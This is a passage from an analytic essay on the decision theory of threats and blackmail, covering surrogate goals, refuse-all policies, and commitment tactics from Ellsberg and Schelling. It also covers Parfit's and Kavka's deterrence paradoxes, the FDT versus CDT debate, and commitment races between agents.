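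Much of the writing on such mistakes comes from work on surrogate goals. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes an agent who adopts a goal she did not originally care about, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of what she valued before. If a threat is then carried out, she loses less by her original standards. Surrogate goals therefore change H, while a refuse-all policy changes r.

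*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty about the other agent from private information and from credibility problems. In its model of uncertainty, the threatener and target may be unsure about each other, but both know how unsure they are. With private information, one of them knows something relevant that the other doesn't, such as what the painting means to Bob. With a credibility problem, Alice may not believe Bob even if he tells the truth about himself.

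A refuser can face all three, and they call for different remedies. Bob can allow for uncertainty when he estimates r, but if the problem is private information, he has to decide what to reveal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions that misrepresenting one's values might also be a useful strategy against threats. It adds that a threatener may think an agent's change of goals is a ruse even when it is real. A threatener may likewise disbelieve someone who sincerely decides to refuse all threats.

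### Should a refuser adjust to the error rate?

Fiona switches from refusing to paying when the blackmailer's error rate passes 0.1 per cent. This saves her money if the rate and the demand are both fixed. At an error rate of 1 per cent, for example, refusing would cost her $10,000 on average, while paying would cost $1,000.

But a threatener who knows she will pay anything below $10,000 at that error rate can ask for $9,900 instead of $1,000. She still pays, because refusing would cost her $100 more on average. Nearly all the benefit of her flexibility now goes to the threateners, and those who would never have threatened a refuser now collect from her too.

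Flexibility also gives threateners a reason to become less accurate, or to seem so. Suppose they never threaten a refuser, so r is zero and Fiona pays nothing. If they become careless enough to raise r to 1 per cent, she starts to pay. They lose nothing in her case, since they never have to carry out a threat against someone who pays. If she had a refuse-all policy, one in a hundred of them would threaten her and lose $1,000,000 when the program ran, and the rest would still gain nothing from her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a related argument that the party who is worse at predicting the other may do better, because the better predictor can foresee the other's commitments and has to take them into account.

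Fiona might try to adjust only to mistakes that threateners would have made anyway, and refuse whenever they have cultivated a reputation for error to exploit her. That would remove the incentive to cultivate one, but only if she could tell the two cases apart, and threateners would try to make staged incompetence look real. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. This would protect her against staged incompetence, but if the incompetence were real, she would bear the whole expected loss of rH. She could also refuse with a set probability, just high enough to make threatening her unprofitable, which would reduce her expected loss from each mistaken threat.

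The case for adjusting the policy is strongest when neither the demand nor the error rate depends on the target. For example, the author of ransomware that demands the same sum from everyone and automatically destroys the files of those who don't pay has never considered what any particular victim would do. The case is weakest against someone who has studied the target and can tailor the demand to her. The temptation to adjust is greatest when the threatened harm is catastrophic, but that is also when such a person could extract the most from a target who adjusts.

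## Commitment and deliberate irrationality in the theory of coercion

A target who weighs each threat on its merits gives threateners a reason to tailor their threats to her, so she may do better if she visibly gives up the freedom to choose. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1950s, before decision theorists began to discuss predictors. In their accounts, one side visibly takes a step that changes what it will do later, and the other side adjusts, so neither has to read the other's source code. Most of their examples concern threateners, because they were thinking about how to make threats of nuclear retaliation believable, but a target can use nearly all the same devices.

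### The target's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg gave his lecture on blackmail on 10 March 1959. Ellsberg described a game in which the victim either complies or resists, and the threatener either accepts this or punishes the victim. With the figures for Alice and Bob, the game looks like this:

| | Alice accepts | Alice punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob complies** | Bob loses $1,000, Alice gains $1,000 | Bob loses $10,000, Alice gains $500 |
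| **Bob resists** | Neither gains or loses | Bob loses $10,000, Alice loses $500 |

Suppose for now that Alice will leave Bob alone if he pays. He would then accept a risk of punishment of up to d/H, or 10 per cent, rather than comply, as in the three-step game. Ellsberg called this maximum the victim's critical risk.

Ellsberg's framing highlights how each side might try to change these risks. Alice wants Bob to think the risk of punishment is above his critical risk. She can make the punishment seem more likely or lower his critical risk by asking for less. If she halves her demand to $500, his critical risk falls to 5 per cent.

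Bank robbers benefit because a teller's critical risk is very low. The money belongs to the bank, so a teller who hands it over loses almost nothing. Even a slight chance of being killed is therefore reason enough to comply. InvestSMART describes several such robberies. One robber left with $5,000 in 1958 after brandishing what looked like a grenade, and another held up two banks with only a polite note. Police arrested an elderly woman during her second robbery and found that her weapon was a glass of tap water. Banks responded by installing locks and alarms that their staff could not override, so that even tellers who were willing to comply could not open the safe.

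Bob can also raise his own critical risk. If he insured $9,500 of his property, Alice's button would cost him only $500. He would then refuse to pay $1,000 even if he were certain that she would press it. But the insurer would have $9,500 at stake, so Alice might send her demand to the insurer instead.

Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can make a threat more plausible, and each has a counterpart that a target can use to make refusal more plausible.

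| Technique | How Alice might use it | How Bob might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding oneself irrevocably | She starts a timer that only a payment will stop | He puts his money where he can't reach it |
| Putting up a forfeit | She leaves a deposit that she loses if she backs down | He agrees to a penalty for paying |
| Making the other side unsure what would be rational | She hints that pressing the button would cost her very little | He hints that he doesn't much care about his property |
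| Seeming irrational | She rants about revenge | He seems unable to understand the threat |

Alice's techniques work by raising Bob's estimate of x, and Bob's techniques work by lowering Alice's estimate of p. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, since each side has only a subjective estimate of the risks and payoffs. Resisting blackmail is also an art, because Bob can calculate that Alice needs p to be above one third, but he can't calculate which gesture will convince her that it is lower.

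### Commitment by the threatener and by the target

Thomas Schelling made commitment the centre of his theory of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for a high price. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather go without the house. If the seller knows all this, his best choice is to accept $16,000, and the buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse.

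Bob could do something similar by promising his friend Carol everything he has left if he ever pays a threatener. If he paid Alice, he would lose the other $9,000 to Carol, so he would have nothing to gain by giving in.

Schelling also points out that the third party can cancel such bets, which weakens them. Carol receives nothing if Bob refuses, so once Alice's timer is running, Carol might release him from his promise for $100. Bob would then pay Alice her $1,000 and keep $8,900. If Alice expects this, the promise won't deter her. The arrangement works better if Carol is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating, or if Bob makes bets with too many people for all of them to release him in time.

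Schelling argues that a commitment is more convincing when it rests on a principle than when it rests on a number. Few people would believe that a union was firmly committed to a wage of $2.07½ and would never accept $2.02¼. Refusing all threats therefore has an advantage over more finely calculated policies. Bob could deter Alice's demand for $1,000 by refusing 70 per cent of the time but not 60 per cent, and she would find it hard to tell which he had chosen. A rule of never paying is much easier to check, because a single payment breaks it.

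A simple rule also leaves less room for excuses. Schelling describes how one side can free the other from a commitment by arguing that it doesn't apply to the case. For instance, Alice might invite Bob to call the $1,000 a consulting fee. Bob can use the same tactic on Alice. Once he has refused, her threat has failed and carrying it out will only cost her money, so they would both like her to back down. But if she has staked her reputation on following through, she needs an excuse that other people will accept, and Schelling warns that the two sides may be unable to cooperate to find one.

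### The last clear chance

Schelling borrowed another idea from the law of accidents. Under the doctrine of the last clear chance, if one driver can no longer prevent a collision but the other still can, the second driver is responsible. Schelling observed that bargainers often gain by leaving the last clear chance to the other side. If one driver is visibly going too fast to stop, the other has to give way.

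Alice's timer leaves the last clear chance with Bob, because once it is running only he can prevent the damage. But if Bob makes himself visibly unable to pay before Alice starts the timer, she has the last clear chance to avoid a loss. If she is a responsive threatener, she leaves him alone. This is the same result as in Mechanical Blackmail, except that Alice can see what Bob has done and doesn't have to predict how he will reason.

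Bob's commitment is simpler than Alice's in one respect. Schelling notes that a threatener has to commit to a conditional choice. Alice must convince Bob that she will press the button if he refuses and leave it alone if he pays. Bob only has to convince her that he will keep his money.

Bob's commitment has to come first, though, and she has to know about it. Schelling writes that the time to show obstinacy or disbelief is before the threatener has made a commitment. If each side commits before learning what the other has done, neither can still prevent the harm. A secret commitment to refuse would take away Bob's option of paying without deterring her.

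Timing matters in the same way when someone cuts off communication. Alice might start her timer, send Bob her demand and then switch off her phone, so that he can't tell her he is unable to pay or talk her out of it. Bob can avoid the threat altogether if Alice knows, before she makes it, that he is out of reach. In Schelling's example, a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling also suggested, without claiming it was practical, a law to confine the friends and relatives of a kidnap victim, so that the kidnappers would have nobody to ask for a ransom. But if Alice doesn't know that Bob is on holiday, he may come home to find that her deadline has passed and his property is gone.

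### Weakness as protection

Schelling also claims that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that can't collect its own taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not.

Extortion depends on several of the target's abilities, and losing any of them may protect him. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests that a person could evade extortion by drugging his brain, moving somewhere conspicuously remote, having a court impound his assets, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling treats the drugged brain and the broken hand as similar because both give a threatener the same reason to give up. He sees rationality as a collection of abilities, some of which depend on things outside the person, such as a hearing aid or a reliable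 postal service.

The secret ballot takes away voters' ability to prove how they voted. A threatener therefore can't tell whether they obeyed, and both sides know that any punishment would have nothing to do with how they actually voted. This can protect people from threats that demand something nobody else can observe, but it would not help Bob, because Alice can see whether she has received $1,000.

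In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes military orders that come close to a refuse-all policy for a whole country. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, even without orders from the government, to assume that any order to stop was false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in retaliation. In April 1940 Switzerland similarly told its soldiers that any sign of surrender was enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks the orders were probably meant to support discipline and morale, but notes that they could also make resistance more credible to an enemy. Officers who assume that every order to stop is false will also ignore a real one, and Schelling warns that such measures can be quite dangerous.

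Schelling's example of a target who seemed unable to understand threats is Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran in the early 1950s. During a dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, British and American diplomats warned him of the harm he might do to his country, but they could not tell whether he understood the warnings. Schelling compares this to threatening a puppy. If the puppy can't understand the threat or can't control itself, the threat won't work, and people are unlikely to make one. Mossadegh's later history shows a limit to this protection, which is that an opponent who sees no use in threats may resort to force. In 1953 he lost power in a coup that British and American intelligence agencies helped to organise.

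### Parfit's armed robbery

The philosopher Derek Parfit turned Schelling's remark about drugs into a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold and threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

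If the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could tell the police the make and number of his car. If the owner ignores the threat, the robber will probably kill one child to show that the threat is serious. But the owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He is soon reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tries torture, the owner cries out that it is agony and asks him to continue.

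No threat can now get the robber into the safe, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the family, because the drugged owner is unlikely to take down the number of the robber's car. The owner might harm himself or his children in this state, but he has no gun, and Parfit judges this risk small compared with the danger from the robber.

Parfit claims that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it is rational for the owner to take the drug. His words and actions under its influence are still irrational. The case shows that a rational person can have good reason to make himself act irrationally for a while. It doesn't show that refusing is itself the rational response to a threat, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares claim about Fiona. A follower of causal decision theory can accept everything Parfit says about the robbery, because drinking the drug causes the robber to give up.

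The owner takes the drug after being threatened, and it still works because the robber hasn't committed himself. If the robber had locked the children in a room with a bomb that only the gold could stop, the drug would come too late. The drug also works only because the robber can see its effects and believes they are real. If he suspected that the owner was acting, he might shoot a child to find out. Finally, the robber has to want the gold and have no wish to kill for its own sake.

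A drug is also a crude way to become immune to threats. While it lasts, the owner can't respond sensibly to anything else, including a fire or an honest offer from the robber to leave. Someone with a settled policy of refusing threats gives up far less, as long as others believe she will keep to it.

### The madman theory

Ellsberg titled another of his 1959 lectures "The Political Uses of Madness". According to the American Mathematical Society, he repeated two lectures from the series in Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar. Kissinger later became national security adviser to Richard Nixon. McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) credit Nixon with coining the term "madman theory" for the idea that a leader gains leverage over other countries if they think he is irrational.

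Nixon hoped to use such a reputation against North Vietnam. Ellsberg recalled in The Massachusetts Review that Nixon made explicit threats to the government in Hanoi but kept them secret from Americans, who would have thought them crazy. Publicity can help commit a leader to a threat, but publicizing these threats might have turned Americans against carrying them out.

Schelling had already expressed doubts about governments that try to look reckless. He describes a 1959 meeting where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. A French general admired this as a shrewd use of irrationality. Schelling accepted that such displays can work, but thought a government that has to appear responsible can't keep looking impetuous forever. He wanted the United States to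 rely instead on commitments that would leave it no attractive way to back down.

Even a credible threat may fail against a determined target. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, a 1970 paper, Ellsberg observed that the American threats and bombing of North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965 closely resembled the models of Schelling and other strategists. The threats and bombing did not compel North Vietnam to give in, but it suffered heavy bombing for refusing.

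Political scientists have since tested whether seeming mad helps. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first statistical test across a large number of cases, and used news reports to measure how far leaders had a reputation for madness. It found that this reputation harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. The reputation sometimes harmed bargaining during a crisis as well, although it could help under certain conditions. One problem with such a measure is that journalists may be quicker to call a leader mad when his country is already in conflict with others.

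The kind of madness may also matter. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) distinguishes leaders who seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from leaders who don't seem to weigh consequences at all. She also distinguishes madness about a particular issue from madness as a general trait. She argues that a reputation for extreme preferences about a particular issue is the most useful in coercive bargaining.

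McManus (2025), in a later talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, offered an explanation for why madness can backfire. It makes threats more credible, but it makes promises of peace less credible. The top right cell of Ellsberg's matrix, where Bob complies and Alice punishes him anyway, shows why this matters. Let y be the probability that Alice presses the button even if Bob pays. Paying then costs him $1,000 plus y times the $9,000 he has left, and refusing still costs him x times $10,000. He should pay only if

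x > 0.1 + 0.9y

Suppose Bob at first puts x at 5 per cent and y at zero, so he would refuse. Alice then starts acting like a madwoman, and he raises x to 30 per cent. If he still trusted her to leave him alone once he had paid, he would now give in. But if her behaviour also leads him to raise y to 25 per cent, paying costs him $3,250 on average and refusing costs $3,000, so he still refuses. If he thought she was equally likely to press the button whatever he did, paying would be a waste of money. Parfit's homeowner has a similar reason not to open the safe.

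This problem is less serious for a target who seems mad, because Alice only has to believe that Bob won't pay, not trust him to keep a promise. But McManus's finding on general deterrence, the part of this research closest to resisting threats, suggests that seeming mad can hurt targets too. Leaders who seemed mad were worse at discouraging challenges, which is what a refuser hopes to do. The comparison is loose, because military challenges aren't always attempts at extortion, and McManus measured whether leaders seemed mad, not whether they were known to refuse demands. If her argument about extreme preferences also applies to targets, Bob would do better to seem reasonable about everything except paying threateners.

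## Whether to refuse once the threat has been made

Bob's announcements, penalties and shows of stubbornness are meant to stop Alice from starting her timer. Suppose she starts it anyway. Bob knows that only a payment will stop it, and he is sure that nobody will ever threaten him again. Should he still refuse, when paying would cost him $1,000 and refusing would cost him $10,000?

### Ruin or one dollar

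Schwarz's 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes an even more lopsided choice. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if she pays him $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, so he may threaten even a person who would refuse. The target is also rationally certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal to future blackmailers.

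Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmail letters. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because she already has a letter and can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection by itself. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

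As in Mechanical Blackmail, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad for the target as losing $100,000, the blackmailer must wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in 100,000. When a reader raised this point in 2022, Schwarz agreed but replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable. One such case is enough for his objection. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens only one refuser in a million, an FDT agent who gets the letter will still refuse, accepting ruin to save $1.

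The objection is stronger against a refuse-all policy than against FDT, because someone following that policy would refuse even a blackmailer whom an FDT agent would pay.

### Being the kind of agent who refuses

A defender of FDT can reply that the target should be the kind of agent who refuses, and that she is that kind of agent only if she does refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". On this view, the letter gives the target no reason to look for a new policy.

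Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a different theory with a similar feature. The theory keeps the causal notion of dependence but applies it to policies, and it does not let the agent use observations made at certain times. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

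Another defence questions whether the target really has a letter. The LessWrong user dxu argued that someone who seems to be facing blackmail could be the real person or a hypothetical version of her. If she would refuse, she is very likely to be hypothetical, because the real person would seldom face the choice. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence is stronger if the blackmailer predicts the target's response by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated target can't tell whether she is real. But Alice bases her prediction only on what she has heard about Bob, so he has no reason to wonder whether he is part of it.

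FDT also has a technical difficulty, because an FDT agent has to work out what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer than it does. Since the procedure is a mathematical function, she has to suppose something mathematically false, and Schwarz notes that nobody has a good account of how to do this. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible. That would make the theory clearer, but he would still reject its advice about the letter.

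Schwarz applies this reasoning to another case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he will go on existing whatever he decides. A reader objected that the father's situation can't have been the same, because the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe that it was the same.

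### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT largely by its results, but whether refusers do better than payers depends on which of them we count. Suppose the blackmailer who misjudges one refuser in a million considers a million payers and a million refusers.

| | People who get a letter | Average loss among those who get one | Average loss among all million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |
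| Refusers | 1 | $100,000 | $0.10 |

Across everyone Schwarz considers, refusers lose a tenth as much as payers, but among people who get a letter, payers do far better. He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better, though he says he can't prove his test is the right one.

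Each test favors one side of the dispute. Schwarz's test compares people who already have letters, which assumes that the target should treat the letter as fixed when she chooses. The population average includes the benefit refusers get from avoiding letters, which a follower of CDT thinks is irrelevant to how she should respond to a letter she already has.

Even someone who cares only about lifetime results may have reason to avoid FDT. Schwarz imagines an environment where someone makes FDT agents choose between bad options and worse ones but gives CDT agents excellent ones. An engineer who expected her creation to live there would be wise not to give it FDT.

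Yudkowsky and Soares would call this environment unfair. They point out that one can invent a situation to favour any theory, however silly, such as a predictor that rewards only agents who always choose the alphabetically first action. Blackmail is fair by their standard because only the target's behaviour matters to the blackmailer, and a scheme that punishes people who will predictably refuse is fair for the same reason. An FDT agent can adapt to such a scheme by paying, but a person who refuses all threats cannot.

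Schwarz answers that the two sides don't agree on what is fair. A CDT agent can say that blackmail is unfair too, because by the time she chooses, the outcome depends partly on the letter, which is outside her control. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, FDT often does better, but Schwarz thinks they tailored the definition to their theory.

### The earlier dispute about deterrence

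Philosophers had much the same argument about nuclear weapons. A country that intends to retaliate if attacked is in a similar position to a target who intends to refuse threats. Each hopes the intention will deter the other side. If deterrence fails, acting on the intention does harm and achieves nothing.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would probably detect a bluff. The intention would very likely deter the attack, and retaliation would do at most roughly as much harm as the attack. But if the rival attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

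This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka explains that we usually judge an intention by the intended act because the act is normally the intention's only important effect. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, because it changes how other people behave whether or not anyone acts on it. Bob's intention to refuse has such an effect if it keeps Alice from starting her timer.

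Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, because the agent can already see that the reasons against retaliating would be conclusive. Such a person might pledge to retaliate, but he would only be trying to form the intention. Kavka was writing about moral reasons, but Bob has a similar problem. If he believes that refusing would be irrational once the timer was running, he can't sincerely plan to refuse, even if he announces that he will.

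In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) compares three responses. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong because carrying it out would be wrong. David Gauthier held that carrying it out is right because forming it was right. Lewis agreed with Kavka that one can be right and the other wrong.

| | Should one form the intention? | Should one carry it out if deterrence fails? |
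|---|---|---|
| Kenny | No | No |
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes |
| Kavka and Lewis | Yes | No |

Lewis points out that Gauthier was discussing rationality while Kavka and Kenny were mostly discussing morality, but he thinks this makes no difference when the agent's ends are good and the stakes are high. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took Gauthier's side on morality and held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

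Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a refuser the same two answers as Gauthier does. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed the similarity to Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, though they do name a later paper by Gauthier among the forerunners of their theory.

In a 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier argued that someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different actions, so he can consistently judge the first right and the second wrong, even if the first might cause the second. On this view, Bob was right to make himself someone who would refuse, but now that the timer is running he should pay if he can still bring himself to.

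Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that a deterrent policy requires only the intention to retaliate. If the policy succeeds, nobody has to act on that intention. Any retaliation that does follow is an unwelcome side effect of having formed it.

These replies are strongest when the threatener responds to an intention, since Bob could sincerely intend on Monday to refuse and still pay on Tuesday. A perfect predictor would respond to what he was going to do on Tuesday, so he could be safe from her only if he was going to refuse. Lewis could accept this and say that the predictor rewards people who are going to act irrationally. In Schwarz's case, though, the predictor has already made her mistake. Someone who holds Lewis's view sees no point in refusing, while an FDT agent still refuses because the agent's choice also determines what a more accurate prediction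 would have been.

MacIntosh (2013) explains that Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to justify both keeping promises to cooperate and carrying out threats to retaliate. Gauthier's later theory, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), was meant to justify only keeping promises. One difference between promises and threats is that a person who keeps a costly promise has often already gained from other people's trust. Someone whose threat has failed to deter an attack has gained nothing from making it, and will lose more by carrying it out.

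### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Gauthier's claim about retaliation was part of a more general theory that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Parfit tests this theory with an example in which two men live on a desert island and can see each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. This seems a sensible precaution, but the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

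Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better. The threat-ignorer acquired his disposition for this reason, so on this view he should keep the coconut and die, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. Gauthier later added the condition that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so the man no longer has to ignore the threat.

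Parfit then changes the example so that being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life. His life has therefore gone better because of the disposition, even if he now dies from acting on it. A rescue party has also just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that he should refuse and die. Parfit sees no reason for the man to die by acting on a disposition merely because it once saved him.

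Gauthier argued that someone might reasonably believe a disposition to ignore threats would be less valuable if it had any exceptions. He was right about an exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore, because the threatener could always make a bigger threat. An exception for threats made after a rescue party has landed would weaken the disposition much less, since the threatener can't summon the rescuers and would have little time to exploit their arrival. An exception for one-off threats would let Schwarz's target pay the $1, but it would also expose her to any blackmailer who could convince her that he would never come back.

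Parfit's strongest case against Gauthier is a variation on the armed robbery, in which the owner of a safe takes a drug that makes him too irrational to threaten. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so the owner's crazy behaviour has no effect on the robber. While the drug lasts, the owner burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's theory, burning them is rational because it results from a state that was in his interests. This is very hard to believe, and the case shows that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when having it is rational.

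The example does not refute FDT, however. The robber gives up because he sees that threats won't open the safe, and he would do so whether or not the owner burned his own manuscripts. An FDT agent in the owner's place would see that a decision procedure that recommended burning them would bring her only a loss. Refusing a blackmailer is different because his decision to make the threat depends on whether he expects her to refuse. A defender of FDT can therefore agree with Parfit that a useful disposition doesn't make every resulting act rational, but she still has to defend the claim that a target should choose as if the blackmailer's past prediction depended on her choice, which Schwarz denies.

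Another of Parfit's arguments does apply to FDT. Gauthier suggested that people who thought it irrational to act on a useful intention might be unable to form it, and so might be better off believing that acting on it was rational. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, the low average losses of refusers show that being an FDT agent can be beneficial, but a CDT agent can accept this and still think that refusing is irrational once the letter has arrived.

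### Pride and other changed values

Schwarz suggests that an agent can refuse threats without giving up CDT if she cares about something besides the demand and the harm. In his example, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and considers demanding hush money. If Donald refused and exposed her blackmail, both would suffer, so a purely selfish Donald would pay. But if he were proud enough to prefer bringing Stormy down with him, refusing would be his best choice under ordinary CDT. If Stormy knew this, she would have no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. He also thinks evolution may have protected people from threats by giving them such concerns.

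We can measure Bob's pride by the sum of money he would hate losing as much as he would hate giving in to Alice. If he is certain to lose $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000, he will refuse only if his pride is worth more than $9,000 to him. Schwarz's target would need pride worth more than $99,999 to refuse a demand for $1. Alice could also overcome any fixed amount of pride with a big enough threat. If Bob's pride were worth $9,500, he would still pay $1,000 to avoid losing $11,000. To refuse every threat, he would have to care more about not giving in than about anything anyone could do to him.

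The reader who corrected Schwarz on fallible blackmailers objected that adding pride to an agent's values confuses its goals with its strategy. The objection is fair if an engineer adds pride solely to stop the agent from paying. It applies less to someone who already values her independence and would feel humiliated by giving in, because refusing serves something she cares about.

Lewis discusses a similar problem about implanting an intention in oneself. To intend to retaliate, a person needs a motive, and that motive looks like a desire that would make retaliation rational. Gauthier might then be right after all, at least about rationality. Lewis answers that if the new desire doesn't fit with the person's other desires, retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one desire without serving the whole set. By this standard, it matters whether Bob's pride is part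 of his character or something he acquired only to deter Alice.

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) considers whether a rational agent could have senseless revenge as one of her ends. MacIntosh proposes that agents revise their aims so that carrying out their intentions would serve those aims. Lewis thinks some vengefulness is inseparable from loyalty to one's country, at least for people like us. So a desire to hit back may fit a person's other values better than it first appears to, though Lewis doesn't think this could excuse massive nuclear retaliation.

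People who change their values can still end up worse off by their old values. If Alice misjudges a proud Bob and presses the button, he loses $10,000, as he would have without his pride, though he may regret it less. As with other ways of binding oneself to refuse, a CDT agent has reason to acquire pride only while doing so can still influence the threatener. If Bob isn't already proud when the timer starts, becoming proud would make him refuse and lose $9,000 more than if he gave in, and it wouldn't stop the timer.

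## When threatener and target have both committed themselves

Schelling saw that whether a commitment works depends on timing. If Alice starts her timer and Bob binds himself to refuse, neither knowing of the other's commitment, she spends $500 ruining him and nobody gains. A target who wants to rely on refusing therefore needs some reason to think that his commitment will take priority over the threatener's.

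### The Countess and the Baron

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model he learned from Yudkowsky at a workshop. A Countess has had an affair with a Baron, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Exposure would harm them equally. The numbers are units of utility, which measure how much an outcome matters to each of them.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
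|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals the affair** | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| **Baron stays silent** | Baron +10, Countess −10 | 0 for both |

The Countess chooses only whether to pay. The Baron chooses one of four rules for responding to her: always reveal, never reveal, reveal only if she pays, or reveal only if she doesn't pay, which is blackmail.

To choose a rule, the Baron works out what the Countess would do under each one if she took it as settled. Blackmail is the only rule that would make her pay, because she would then lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. It earns him 10 and the other rules earn him nothing, so he blackmails her and she pays.

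The prospect of his own ruin doesn't deter the Baron, because he never expects to have to reveal anything. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also promise to burn down his palace and kill his dogs if she refused, and the result would be the same as long as he could really commit himself to this.

Armstrong says the Baron has a "superior epistemic vantage", a term he takes from Yudkowsky. The Baron takes the Countess's response into account when he chooses his rule, while she treats that rule as a fact she can't influence. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while also trying to influence it.

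The table itself doesn't favor the Baron, however. The same payoffs lead to no blackmail if the Countess chooses a policy first and he treats it as settled. If she always pays, he collects his 10. If she never pays, he would lose 100 by revealing the affair and nothing by staying silent, so he stays silent. She therefore chooses never to pay.

### What it means to commit first

One reader of Armstrong's post asked what would stop the Countess from having already committed herself never to respond to blackmail. Another replied that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has publicly committed himself, the Countess expects him to follow through, and it is too late for her own commitment to help.

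Other readers doubted that "first" means anything here. If a computer program's source code already settles how it will respond to every threat, there is no later moment when it becomes committed. It can only show others its code. One reader suggested it would be more useful to say that an agent commits first if the other side learns of that commitment before making one. By this definition, a Countess who has always been too stubborn to pay hasn't lost merely because the Baron spoke before she had thought about blackmail.

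In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how those consequences came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

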